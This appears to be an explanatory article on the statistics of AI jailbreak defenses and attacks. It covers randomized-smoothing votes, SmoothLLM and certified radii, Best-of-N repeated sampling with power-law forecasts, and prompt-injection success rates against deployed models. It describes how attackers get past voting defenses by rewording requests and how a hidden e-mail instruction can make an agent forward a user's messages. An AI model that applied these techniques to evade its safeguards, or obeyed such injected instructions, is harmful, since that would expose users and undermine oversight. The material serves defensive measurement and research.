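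10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163.

The table extends the calculation to larger votes, and to an input that passes on 60% of its copies.

| Copies per vote | Passes the vote, if 30% of copies pass | Attempts for an even chance, if 30% of copies pass | Passes the vote, if 60% of copies pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 16% | 4 | 68% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 40 | 85% |
| 101 | 0.0013% | about 54,000 | 98% |

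Voting makes resampling very slow if the attacker's input fools 30% of the random copies, but at 60% it helps the attacker, whose input now works almost every time. This matters most to an attacker who needs reliable success, such as a mass mailer. An attacker who needs only one success would already have had an 84% chance after two attempts without voting.

A vote does little to make the decision reliable when an input passes on close to half of its copies. An input that passes on 49% of its copies still passes a vote of 101 copies about 42% of the time, and the defender would need about 13,500 copies per vote to bring that down to 1%.

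In the spam example, voting undoes the effect of the noise. The message that scores 5.2 passes 40% of single draws but only 2% of votes with 101 draws, while a message that scores 4.8 passes 98% of those votes. With enough draws, the filter blocks everything above 5 and passes everything below, as it did without noise. Cohen and colleagues, whose 2019 work on images gave smoothing its standard form, proved that the same happens with any linear classifier and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Voting can improve a neural network, however, because its boundary is irregular. An attacker's altered image often sits in a small region that the network misclassifies, and most of its noisy copies fall outside that region.

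The arithmetic also requires the votes to be independent. Drawing noise separately for each vote makes them independent for any one input, but a committee of similar models may share weaknesses. In preliminary experiments with language models acting as judges, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) found that committees from one model family reduced attack success much less than committees from mixed families.

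### From the margin to a guaranteed radius

The size of the majority also gives a guarantee. Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. They classify 100 noisy copies to find the leading label, then another 100,000 to estimate how often the classifier gives that label. From the second batch they calculate a cautious lower limit, p_A. If p_A is above one half, no change to the image smaller than

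R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the majority verdict. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve: 0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70% and 2.33 for 99%. With σ = 0.5, a label that wins 70% of the copies has a radius of 0.26, and one that wins 99% has a radius of 1.16. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of size 1 could turn one black pixel white, or shift 1,000 pixel values by about 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

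The proof works because an attacker's change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the classifier must give many of the same answers. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst classifier consistent with p_A has a flat boundary lying squarely across the attacker's path. For that classifier, a change of size d lowers the share of correct copies to

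Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ),

which reaches one half exactly when d = R. Nobody can guarantee a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier than p_A.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognize. The table shows the best results on ImageNet at each radius.

| Radius | Noise σ | Correct without attack | Correct, with the radius guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
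| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certifying one of these images took 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for an ordinary prediction from 100 copies. It is hard to certify a large radius without many copies. At 99.9% confidence, 100 copies that all agree support a radius of only 1.5σ, and 100,000 that all agree support 3.8σ.

The guarantee applies to a vote over unlimited copies, so a working system still has a small error rate. Cohen and colleagues also point out that if the system declines to answer when the vote is close, an attacker can craft images that force it to decline. A safeguard could block those inputs, but this would also block some legitimate inputs close to the boundary.

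### Voting on prompts

In *SmoothLLM* (2023), Robey, Wong and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They mainly targeted GCG, an automated attack that searches for a suffix, a string of odd characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the whole prompt and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a separate program judges whether each answer is a jailbreak. The system returns one of the answers that agree with the majority.

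Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, two open models. Robey and colleagues reduced both rates to below 1% by using more than six copies of each request and replacing characters in them at random.

The theory assumes that a suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it stops working once at least k of its characters have changed and always works if fewer have. Under this assumption, the chance that an attack fails on one copy is the chance that at least k random changes land in the suffix. The binomial formula behind the first table then gives the result of the vote.

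The outcome depends heavily on k, the number of suffix characters that must change to break the attack. The Llama 2 attack prompts averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is five, the attack fails on about 99% of copies and the vote almost always stops it. If k is twelve, the attack fails on only about 9% of copies, and a vote over ten copies lets it through about 99.9% of the time.

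Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption and found that attack success declines gradually as more characters change. In one fitted curve for GCG on Llama 2, about 10% of attacks still worked after ten changes, and the curve levels off at about 4%. They therefore assume only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes.

If ε is 10% for every suffix and every copy is changed enough, an attack gets past a vote of ten copies only about 0.015% of the time. But the measured 10% is an average over many prompts. If one suffix in ten survives nearly any set of changes, voting doesn't stop that suffix, and the success rate stays near 10%. The new certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense.

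### Attacks that take the vote into account

Robey and colleagues tried an adapted version of GCG on SmoothLLM. GCG normally relies on gradients, which SmoothLLM's character changes don't have, so the researchers optimized suffixes against a similar defense that does have gradients and then used them on SmoothLLM. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) later tested SmoothLLM against a stronger attack, which searches for a suffix by running the complete defended system. Against defenses without randomness, this attack reduced refusals to between 0 and 2%. Three open models using SmoothLLM still refused 62 to 68% of 50 harmful requests. Roughly a third of the attacks therefore succeeded, whereas Robey and colleagues had reported under 1%.

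Chen and colleagues think even the 62 to 68% is too favorable. Their attack could add 20 tokens (words or word fragments), enough to change how a safety detector classifies a request. They suspect that noise made successful suffixes harder to find but did not remove them. Testers of noisy image classifiers face the same problem. The figures are also rough because the test counted refusals by looking for set phrases.

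Attacks in ordinary language, such as PAIR, are less fragile than strings of odd characters. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a request until the target complies. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested stored attack prompts on Vicuna and found that SmoothLLM lowered GCG's success rate from 94% to 7%, but PAIR's only from 84% to 66%. In *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), one attack based on meaning succeeded 92% of the time without a defense and 96 to 100% with SmoothLLM. A majority vote would produce such a rise if most copies already succeeded. The paper suggests another explanation, that the garbled text may fall outside what the model learned to refuse.

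### Gentler noise and repaired copies

Changing characters also damages legitimate requests. Hase and colleagues scored Vicuna's answers on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model compares them with reference answers. SmoothLLM lowered the score from 61.5 to 27.8.

Hase and colleagues' own method, RESTA, adds noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. The model predicts the next token of the answer for each of ten noisy copies of the prompt, and the most common prediction is added to all ten. Voting stops after 20 tokens and the model continues from the original prompt, because an answer that opens with a refusal usually remains one. At one noise level, RESTA cut GCG's success rate to 2% and PAIR's to 30%, with an AlpacaEval score of 50.3. Hase and colleagues tested only stored prompts, so these results don't show how well RESTA would work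 against an attacker who adapts.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed another approach, which changes the wording of each copy while keeping the meaning. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine this approach with random damage. They alter characters or words in each copy, then repair the copy by, for example, correcting its spelling, paraphrasing it or translating it. The model answers the repaired copies, and if most of the answers comply, the system answers the original prompt.

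The next table gives their results when PAIR attacks the defended system directly. It also gives the share of prompts whose instructions the model followed correctly in a separate test. Erase-and-Check is a non-random method that searches through parts of the prompt for signs of an attack.

| Defense | PAIR success, Vicuna | Instructions followed, Vicuna | PAIR success, GPT-3.5 | Instructions followed, GPT-3.5 |
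|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 38.1% | 56% | 63.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 60% | 19.8% | 40% | 44.0% |
| Erase-and-Check | 12% | 19.3% | 10% | 47.2% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 22% | 36.7% | 16% | 61.2% |

Repairing the copies preserves nearly all of the model's usefulness, and the defense stops many more attacks than SmoothLLM. However, the results are for older models, and PAIR still succeeds on about one in five requests to Vicuna.

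### What the 2026 guarantees assume

Lin and colleagues prove that a vote of N copies refuses an attack with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy alone leads to a refusal with probability at least

1/2 + √[ln(1/ε) / (2N)].

For ten copies and a 99% guarantee, the required refusal rate is 98%, so the theorem applies only if the model already refuses almost every copy. The exact binomial calculation lowers the requirement for ten copies to about 78%, and with 100 copies the theorem requires only 65%. But under either calculation, the guarantee depends on a refusal rate that the defender has to measure for each attack, so it can't rule out a new prompt that gets through on most copies.

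They also argue that enough disruption will always raise the refusal rate to the required level. This assumes that each extra percent of disruption increases refusals by at least a fixed amount, which they call a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant normally sets an upper limit on how fast something can change, so it can't guarantee the minimum increase that the argument needs.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how an attack works. The system shows the model random fragments of the user's text, with the other tokens hidden, and takes a majority vote on whether the request is harmful. The model is also trained to judge such fragments. In the paper's tests on Llama 3, the defense cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. Usefulness on harmless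 requests was 94.1%, compared with 74.3% for a defense that alters characters.

An attacker who replaces R tokens can affect only the fragments that contain at least one of them. Let P₀ be the share of fragments that contain none. In the worst case, the vote of every affected fragment changes, so the verdict is safe only if the majority's lead is greater than 2 − 2P₀. Cheng and colleagues print the condition as 1 − 2P₀, which is too lenient. If each fragment contains half the tokens, a single replacement affects half the fragments and could overturn even a unanimous vote, yet any majority would meet the printed condition.

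With the corrected condition, the fragments have to be short. For a 20-token request and four-token fragments, P₀ is 63% if the attacker replaces two tokens, so the defender can guarantee the verdict if at least 87% of fragments look harmful. If the attacker replaces three, even a unanimous vote can't guarantee it. The measured drop in attack success doesn't depend on the formula, but any radius calculated from the printed version may be too large.

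### Blocking without a majority

A defender can get a larger radius by blocking an input when only a small share of its copies look harmful. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, do this for filters that judge text and images together. For Gaussian noise and a blocking threshold τ, the radius becomes

σ × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)].

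If 70% of copies look harmful, the radius is 0.52σ with a threshold of 50% and 2.85σ with a threshold of 1%. But with the 1% threshold, the filter would also block a harmless input if 2% of its copies looked harmful.

Delattre and colleagues also show that separate guarantees for the text and the image don't imply a guarantee for the pair. An attacker could stay within both limits and still change the joint decision.

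Chen and colleagues needed an even lower threshold to certify safety detectors for text. Their detectors flagged a request if its average harm score over the noisy copies exceeded 0.000046, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a million copies per request, they could guarantee that the verdict of a detector based on GPT-4o would stay the same after an average of two token replacements. When the noise altered characters, the guarantee covered an average of between two and four character changes, depending on the model. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in a smaller comparison, the average number of changes covered fell to zero.

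### The price of each vote

A vote of N copies takes about N times as much computation as a single copy. Lin and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds for one copy, 1.6 seconds for two and 7.7 seconds for ten. Two copies can help a lot because an attack must then succeed on both. SmoothLLM with two copies reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 52% to about 3%.

Robey and colleagues argue that attacking takes much more work than defending, since GCG uses about 256,000 queries to find one suffix, while SmoothLLM typically uses at most 20 per prompt. But the defender has to run the vote on every request, including harmless ones, and an attacker can reuse a prompt that works. Another attack, PAIR, needs far fewer queries than GCG.

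### Rewording moves outside the radius

All these text guarantees count changed characters or tokens, which is a poor measure of changes in meaning. Chen and colleagues estimated that someone would have to remove an average of about three tokens from each of their test requests to make it harmless. A detector that judges meaning correctly should therefore change its verdict for some three-token changes, because they make the request harmless.

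A paraphrase can replace nearly every word and still ask for the same thing. It lies far outside a radius of two tokens, so the guarantee for the original request doesn't cover it. The defender could certify the paraphrase separately, but only if the detector already classifies most of its noisy copies as harmful, or enough to reach a lower threshold.

Voting makes it nearly useless to resend a prompt that usually fails, so the attacker needs a wording that gets through on more than half of its copies. If 2% of rewordings do, an attacker who tries 35 independently chosen ones has about an even chance of finding one. That wording will then pass the vote almost every time.

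## Repeated requests to a language model that usually refuses

A language model that answers without a vote draws each token at random, and that single series of draws determines whether it refuses. Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but seldom makes them impossible. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) compared a Qwen model before and after the training that teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An automated judge flagged the answer as harmful in about half of typical attempts before the training and about 1% afterwards.

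That 1% is the per-attempt success probability, p. The model samples randomly for every answer, so an attacker can ask again and may get a different one. Nobody added this randomness as a defense. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, note that researchers have studied random sampling for its effect on the quality and variety of generated text. Sampling can also improve reasoning if a model works through a problem several times and combines the results.

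### What temperature changes

Before each draw, the model gives every possible next token a score. A setting called temperature, T, controls how the scores turn into probabilities. If a token has the score z, the model draws it with a probability proportional to

e^(z/T).

Suppose an answer can open with either a refusal or an agreement to help, and at temperature T = 1 the refusal is 999 times as likely as the agreement. Dividing the scores by T raises those odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 the refusal is about a million times as likely, and at T = 2 only about 32 times. In the limit as T approaches zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, which here is the refusal.

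A full answer takes many draws, and the chance that it turns out harmful seems to respond less strongly to temperature. Biroli ran the same 100 requests at five temperatures. If whole answers followed the rule for single tokens, a request with p = 1% at T = 1 would have p = 0.01% at T = 0.5. The measurements fit better with

p = e^(−α − η/T),

where η is an obstacle that a higher temperature makes easier to overcome, and α is one that temperature doesn't affect. With α at 2.14, the average for one of the models, the same request would have a p of about 0.085% at T = 0.5, more than eight times what the simple rule gives.

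Testing each request only once may not reveal the effect of temperature. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports that average success on one attempt hardly changed with temperature, except at the highest settings, while the chances of success for individual requests spread out a great deal. This matters when an attacker can repeat requests, because repetition helps with every request that succeeds only some of the time, but not with those that always or never succeed.

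Setting a model's temperature to zero works much like a spam filter that hashes the message, because the outcome depends on the input and resending the same input gains little. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeated unchanged text requests 500 times at temperature zero, and their success rate barely rose. Changing the wording can still change the outcome, and their attack sends slightly altered versions of a harmful request until one works. It succeeded on fewer text requests at temperature zero than at temperature 1, but the drop was only 0.7 percentage points for one model and, at its largest, 27.7 for another. Commercial services also gave varying answers at temperature zero.

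### Asking again without changing a word

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests, unchanged, 100 times to Llama 2-7B, a small open model. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. After one attempt at each request, their three automated judges had found no successes. The table gives the share of requests with at least one success in 100 answers.

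| How the answers were judged | Requests with a success |
|---|---|
| No phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal reading by hand | about 42% |

The keyword method counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and some of those answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Still, even 42% is a large rise from zero. If p were the same for every request, a 50% success rate within 100 attempts would mean that p was about 0.7%. A test that made each of the 50 requests once would then have a 71% chance of finding no harmful answers.

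*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger version of this experiment. The researchers drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests, again unchanged. For comparison, they also had each model answer each request once, always choosing the most likely token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, likeliest tokens | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
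|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, this is a rise from five requests to about 232. The ranking of the models can change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but to more requests after 1,000 samples.

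Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer. They alter a copy of the model so that it complies more readily, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the copy. An answer that is 100 times as likely from the copy counts as one hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an outsider can't use it on a commercial service.

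The shortcut also makes it possible to measure how much p, the chance of a harmful answer, depends on wording. Another model, Grok-3, wrote 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, none of them designed to trick the target model. The estimated p often varied by several powers of ten between wordings of the same request. For one request to Phi-4, it was about one in a million as first written and 19% for the rewording with the highest chance. An attacker who rewords a request instead of repeating it may therefore find a version with far better odds.

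Luo and Gowda drew only one to five answers per request, from small models including DistilGPT-2 and Gemma. They too found that a single answer understates how often a model can fail, and they concluded that about three answers reveal most of the observable vulnerability, with diminishing returns after that. Five answers are too few to support that conclusion for a model that usually refuses. When p is 1%, three answers raise the chance of a success from 1% to 3%, and five raise it to 5%. The early gains come from requests that the model answers fairly often, and the gains flatten after three or four answers mostly because the model has already answered most of those. The 10,000-answer experiment shows how many harder requests can remain.

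### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Hughes and colleagues tested commercial models from 2024 with 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. When they sent up to 10,000 altered versions of each request, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 89% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to only one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when asked once in the original words, but to 41% of them within 100 altered versions.

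Within 500 attempts at temperature 1, attacks that altered the request succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many text requests as attacks that repeated it unchanged, depending on the model. Hughes and colleagues attributed this to the greater variety of inputs, and found no pattern connecting particular alterations with particular requests.

Most of the successful prompts were unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent each one 100 more times at temperature 1, it worked between 15% and 46% of the time on average, depending on the model. At temperature 0 the averages were only slightly higher, but individual prompts tended to work either nearly always or almost never. This unreliability doesn't matter to an attacker who wants only one answer, because the prompt has already produced it.

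### Why failure falls as a power law

Hughes and colleagues noticed a regularity in their curves. If S is the share of requests broken within k attempts, then over much of the range

−log S ≈ c × k^(−a),

where c and a are constants for each model. When S is close to 1, −log S is almost the same as the share of requests that still hold out. Ten times as many attempts then divide that share by 10^a, which is a factor of two if a is 0.3. This kind of relationship is called a power law.

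Failure falls much more slowly this way than under the formula for identical attempts, which makes it fall exponentially.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained the gap using data from Best-of-N jailbreaking. For each individual request, the attacker's failure rate did fall exponentially with repeated attempts, but the average across requests fell more slowly because some requests were harder than others. The easy requests succeed early, so after many attempts the average depends almost entirely on the hard ones.

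A common way to describe the differences is to assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is

f(p) = p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean is a/(a + b). A request with probability p survives k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so the average share that survives is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b).

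The integral is easy because multiplying by (1 − p)^k only changes one exponent, from b − 1 to b + k − 1, which gives another Beta curve. In terms of the gamma function, Γ, which extends factorials to all positive numbers, the result equals

[Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + k) / Γ(a + b + k)].

The first bracket doesn't depend on k. In the second, the two arguments of Γ differ by a. When k is large, raising the argument by one multiplies Γ by roughly k, so raising it by a multiplies Γ by roughly k^a. The average failure therefore falls in proportion to k^(−a).

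After k attempts, most requests with p well above 1/k have succeeded at least once, and most with p well below 1/k have not. When k is large, the share of a Beta distribution below 1/k is roughly proportional to (1/k)^a, so the share of requests that the model has always refused falls at roughly that rate.

With a = 1 and b = 99, the mean is 1% and the exact expression simplifies to 99/(99 + k). After 100 attempts, 99/199 of the requests have been refused every time, so the success rate is 50%. After 1,000 attempts, it is 91%. The table compares these results with those for identical requests and for a more uneven distribution, also with a mean of 1%.

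| Attempts | Every request has p = 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.3, 29.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 36% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 66% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 83% |

The three columns are indistinguishable in a test with one attempt and differ only slightly with ten. Variation in difficulty between requests helps the defender on average, but the requests that get answered within the first few attempts are ones that a patient attacker would get answered anyway.

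Because p varies across requests, each failure also lowers the attacker's estimate of p for the request being repeated. If p follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, its average among requests that have failed k times is a/(a + b + k). For Beta(1, 99), an attacker who has failed 900 times should estimate the next attempt's chance of success at 0.1%, a tenth of what it was at the start. At that point, asking for something else or trying a different approach makes more sense than repeating the request for much longer.

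Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law depends only on the distribution near p = 0. Under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent a exactly when the density there behaves like p^(a−1). Llama 3 8B was the exception in the data. Its failure rate fell faster than a power law because the attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed the decline.

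### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this mathematics into a forecasting method called SABER. They make a modest number of attempts at each request, usually 100, and count the successes. They then find the a and b that best explain the counts, and extend the measured failure rate from n attempts to a larger number N with

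failure(N) ≈ failure(n) × (n/N)^a.

In their data, the attack from Best-of-N jailbreaking succeeded on 83.3% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini within 200 attempts, and the fitted a was 0.37. To forecast the result at 1,000 attempts, the formula multiplies the 16.7% failure rate by (1/5)^0.37, or about 0.55. This gives a failure rate of 9.2%, or 90.8% success. The measured success rate was 92.6%.

Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on two models with two judges, and used 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true values. The Beta fit's forecasts for 1,000 attempts, made from 100, were wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for identical attempts, was wrong by 12.0 points. The simpler method treats a request that failed 100 times as if it could never succeed, whereas the Beta fit uses the other requests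 to estimate how likely that request is to succeed later.

For a fixed total number of attempts, testing many requests is better than testing a few thoroughly. With 10,000 attempts and typical values of a and b, Feng and colleagues estimated a most precisely by making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

The two fitted numbers also explain why the attack that does best on one attempt can fall behind over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, the ADV-LLM attack had a = 0.16 and b = 0.44, which gives an average success rate of 27% on one attempt. The attack from Best-of-N jailbreaking had a = 0.37 and b = 2.14, which gives 15%. It overtook ADV-LLM at 15 attempts, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. The formula implies that risk grows slowly when a is small, although Feng and colleagues write that it grows fast. With a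 = 0.16, making ten times as many attempts removes only 31% of the remaining failures. ADV-LLM would need about 20 million attempts to reach 95% success, if the formula still held for that many.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) measures reliable success by counting a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. This success rate falls as k grows, whereas the chance of at least one success rises. If the success probability follows a Beta distribution across requests, the rate falls in proportion to k^(−b). With the values fitted for ADV-LLM, 65% of requests would succeed at least once in 100 attempts, and about 3% would succeed all 100 times.

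### Where the forecasts can go wrong

SABER assumes that the Beta curve has the right shape. Feng and colleagues tested this on their 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Nine passed, one was marginal and two failed, apparently because unusually many requests had a p close to 0 or 1. A pass is only weak evidence that the curve can forecast success after thousands of attempts, because requests with a p of one in 10,000 determine that success, and 100 attempts give very little information about them.

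A Beta distribution also assumes that every request can eventually succeed, so every forecast approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues offer a version that treats a share π of requests as unbreakable, so that success levels off at 1 − π. This version seems necessary for some defended models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests several training methods against Best-of-N jailbreaking. One of the methods it compares with its own, applied to Llama 2-7B, allowed 40.7% success at 1,200 attempts and 53.3% at 2,400. A power law through those two points would reach about 68% at 7,200 attempts, but the measured figure was 58.0%, unchanged since 6,000.

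The paper's method did better on that model, cutting the success rate within 7,200 attempts from 98% to 14%. On Gemma 2-2B, it cut the rate from 82% to 12%, about the same as the other methods. A level curve doesn't prove that the remaining requests are safe, because a request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success per attempt would fail on all 7,200 attempts 93% of the time.

Biroli tested the power law by making 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests to two small Qwen models. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising with more attempts instead of staying fixed. Biroli fitted this model to 100 randomly altered versions of each request, with 300 answers to each version. Its forecasts of the failure rate for up to 10,000 versions, with one answer each,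 were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 on one Qwen model and 2 on the other for the Beta method.

Feng and colleagues noticed that their forecasts tend to be too low, which a rising exponent would explain. Hughes and colleagues also underestimated final success for the models that were easiest to break. For a tester, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

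Part of the rise in the exponent comes from the size of the test set. Once only the hardest request is still refused, the average failure rate is that request's (1 − p)^k divided by the number of requests, which falls exponentially. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that success can switch from polynomial to exponential growth. Biroli thinks this switch may come from using a limited number of requests. With the stricter of Biroli's two judges, the exponent still rose even though the hardest request needed more than 10,000 attempts.

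None of these forecasts applies to a different set of requests, a different attack or a different judge. Feng and colleagues say the same of a and b, which describe one combination of requests, attack and judge and are not constants of the model.

### A judge that is wrong once in a hundred answers

All these counts depend on a judge, usually another language model, which labels thousands of answers as harmful or harmless. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of answers by the same formula as the chance of at least one real success.

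Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that mislabels 1% of harmless answers as harmful. With 50 attempts at each request, it would mark at least one answer as harmful for 39.5% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

False alarms can outnumber real successes. Suppose p is 0.1% for every request, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. After 100 attempts at each request, 9.5% of requests have succeeded, but the judge has flagged at least one answer for 66.5% of them. Only about one flagged answer in twelve is harmful. In a test on single answers, the same judge would be right about 99% of the time.

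Biroli had two judges label the same answers. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of them as harmful, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. When a person who didn't know the labels checked 500 answers, 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's were correct. These figures imply that Granite wrongly flagged about 3.8% of all answers. If those errors fell evenly on all requests, a request would have a 50% chance of a false success within 18 attempts. With the HarmBench classifier, reaching that chance would take about 1,100 attempts.

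A lenient judge also changes the shape of the curve. If it flags at least 1% of the answers to every request, no request can appear to have a p below 1%. The very hard requests, which produce the power law, then disappear from the data, and success seems to climb quickly to 100%. Something like this may have happened with Granite, which flagged even the hardest of the 400 requests to the smaller Qwen model in about 1% of attempts, so the curve turned exponential after about 100 attempts. With the HarmBench classifier, Biroli's fitted model puts this change at about 20,000 attempts.

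The experiment by Angell and colleagues is open to the same doubt. Over 10,000 attempts, a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false success for 63% of requests. But only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B drew a flagged answer in that many attempts, so the judge can't have wrongly flagged much more than one in 50,000 of that model's answers, if its errors were spread evenly. If the judge was equally reliable on Llama-3.1-8B, false alarms explain at most about 18 of the 74 percentage points there. Its reliability may have differed between the models, though, since longer or stranger answers could cause more false alarms.

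Strict judges also miss harmful answers. In Biroli's check, about 3% of the answers that both judges had passed were harmful, with a plausible range of 1% to 9%. Since the judges passed around 95% of all answers, they probably missed more harmful answers than they caught. Requiring two judges to agree reduces false alarms, but it doesn't catch harmful answers that neither judge flags.

Hughes and colleagues read every flagged answer by hand and counted only those that gave information relevant to the request. This removed the false alarms but introduced a smaller error, because their attack stopped at the first flagged answer, so a false alarm ended the search before it could find a real success. They say this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off, so the final figures for those models are probably too low.

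## Measured success against deployed models after many attempts

Developers publish similar counts for deployed models. Most of these counts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works for someone else. For example, an e-mail might contain hidden instructions to forward the user's recent messages. The attempt succeeds if the agent follows the instructions.

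### The formula and the measurements

In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a coding environment. It also reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% within 200 with extra safeguards.

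Gray Swan later built a new benchmark from attacks people wrote in a public competition. Anthropic used it in the system card, or testing report, for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which also included results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic used an enlarged version in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026).

The table compares these results with the formula for identical independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k. The last column gives the number of such attempts that would have reached the measured rate.

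| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted success | Measured success | Equivalent identical attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 8.5 |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | 21 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, new benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | 7 |
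| Opus 5, new benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% | 10 |
| Fable 5.1, enlarged benchmark | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 14 |

The formula is nearly right for Opus 4.5 at ten attempts but badly wrong at 100. Against targets that had survived ten attempts, each further attempt succeeded only about 0.65% of the time on average, a seventh of the starting rate. Attackers succeed against the easy targets early, as they did with the repeated requests that produced a power law.

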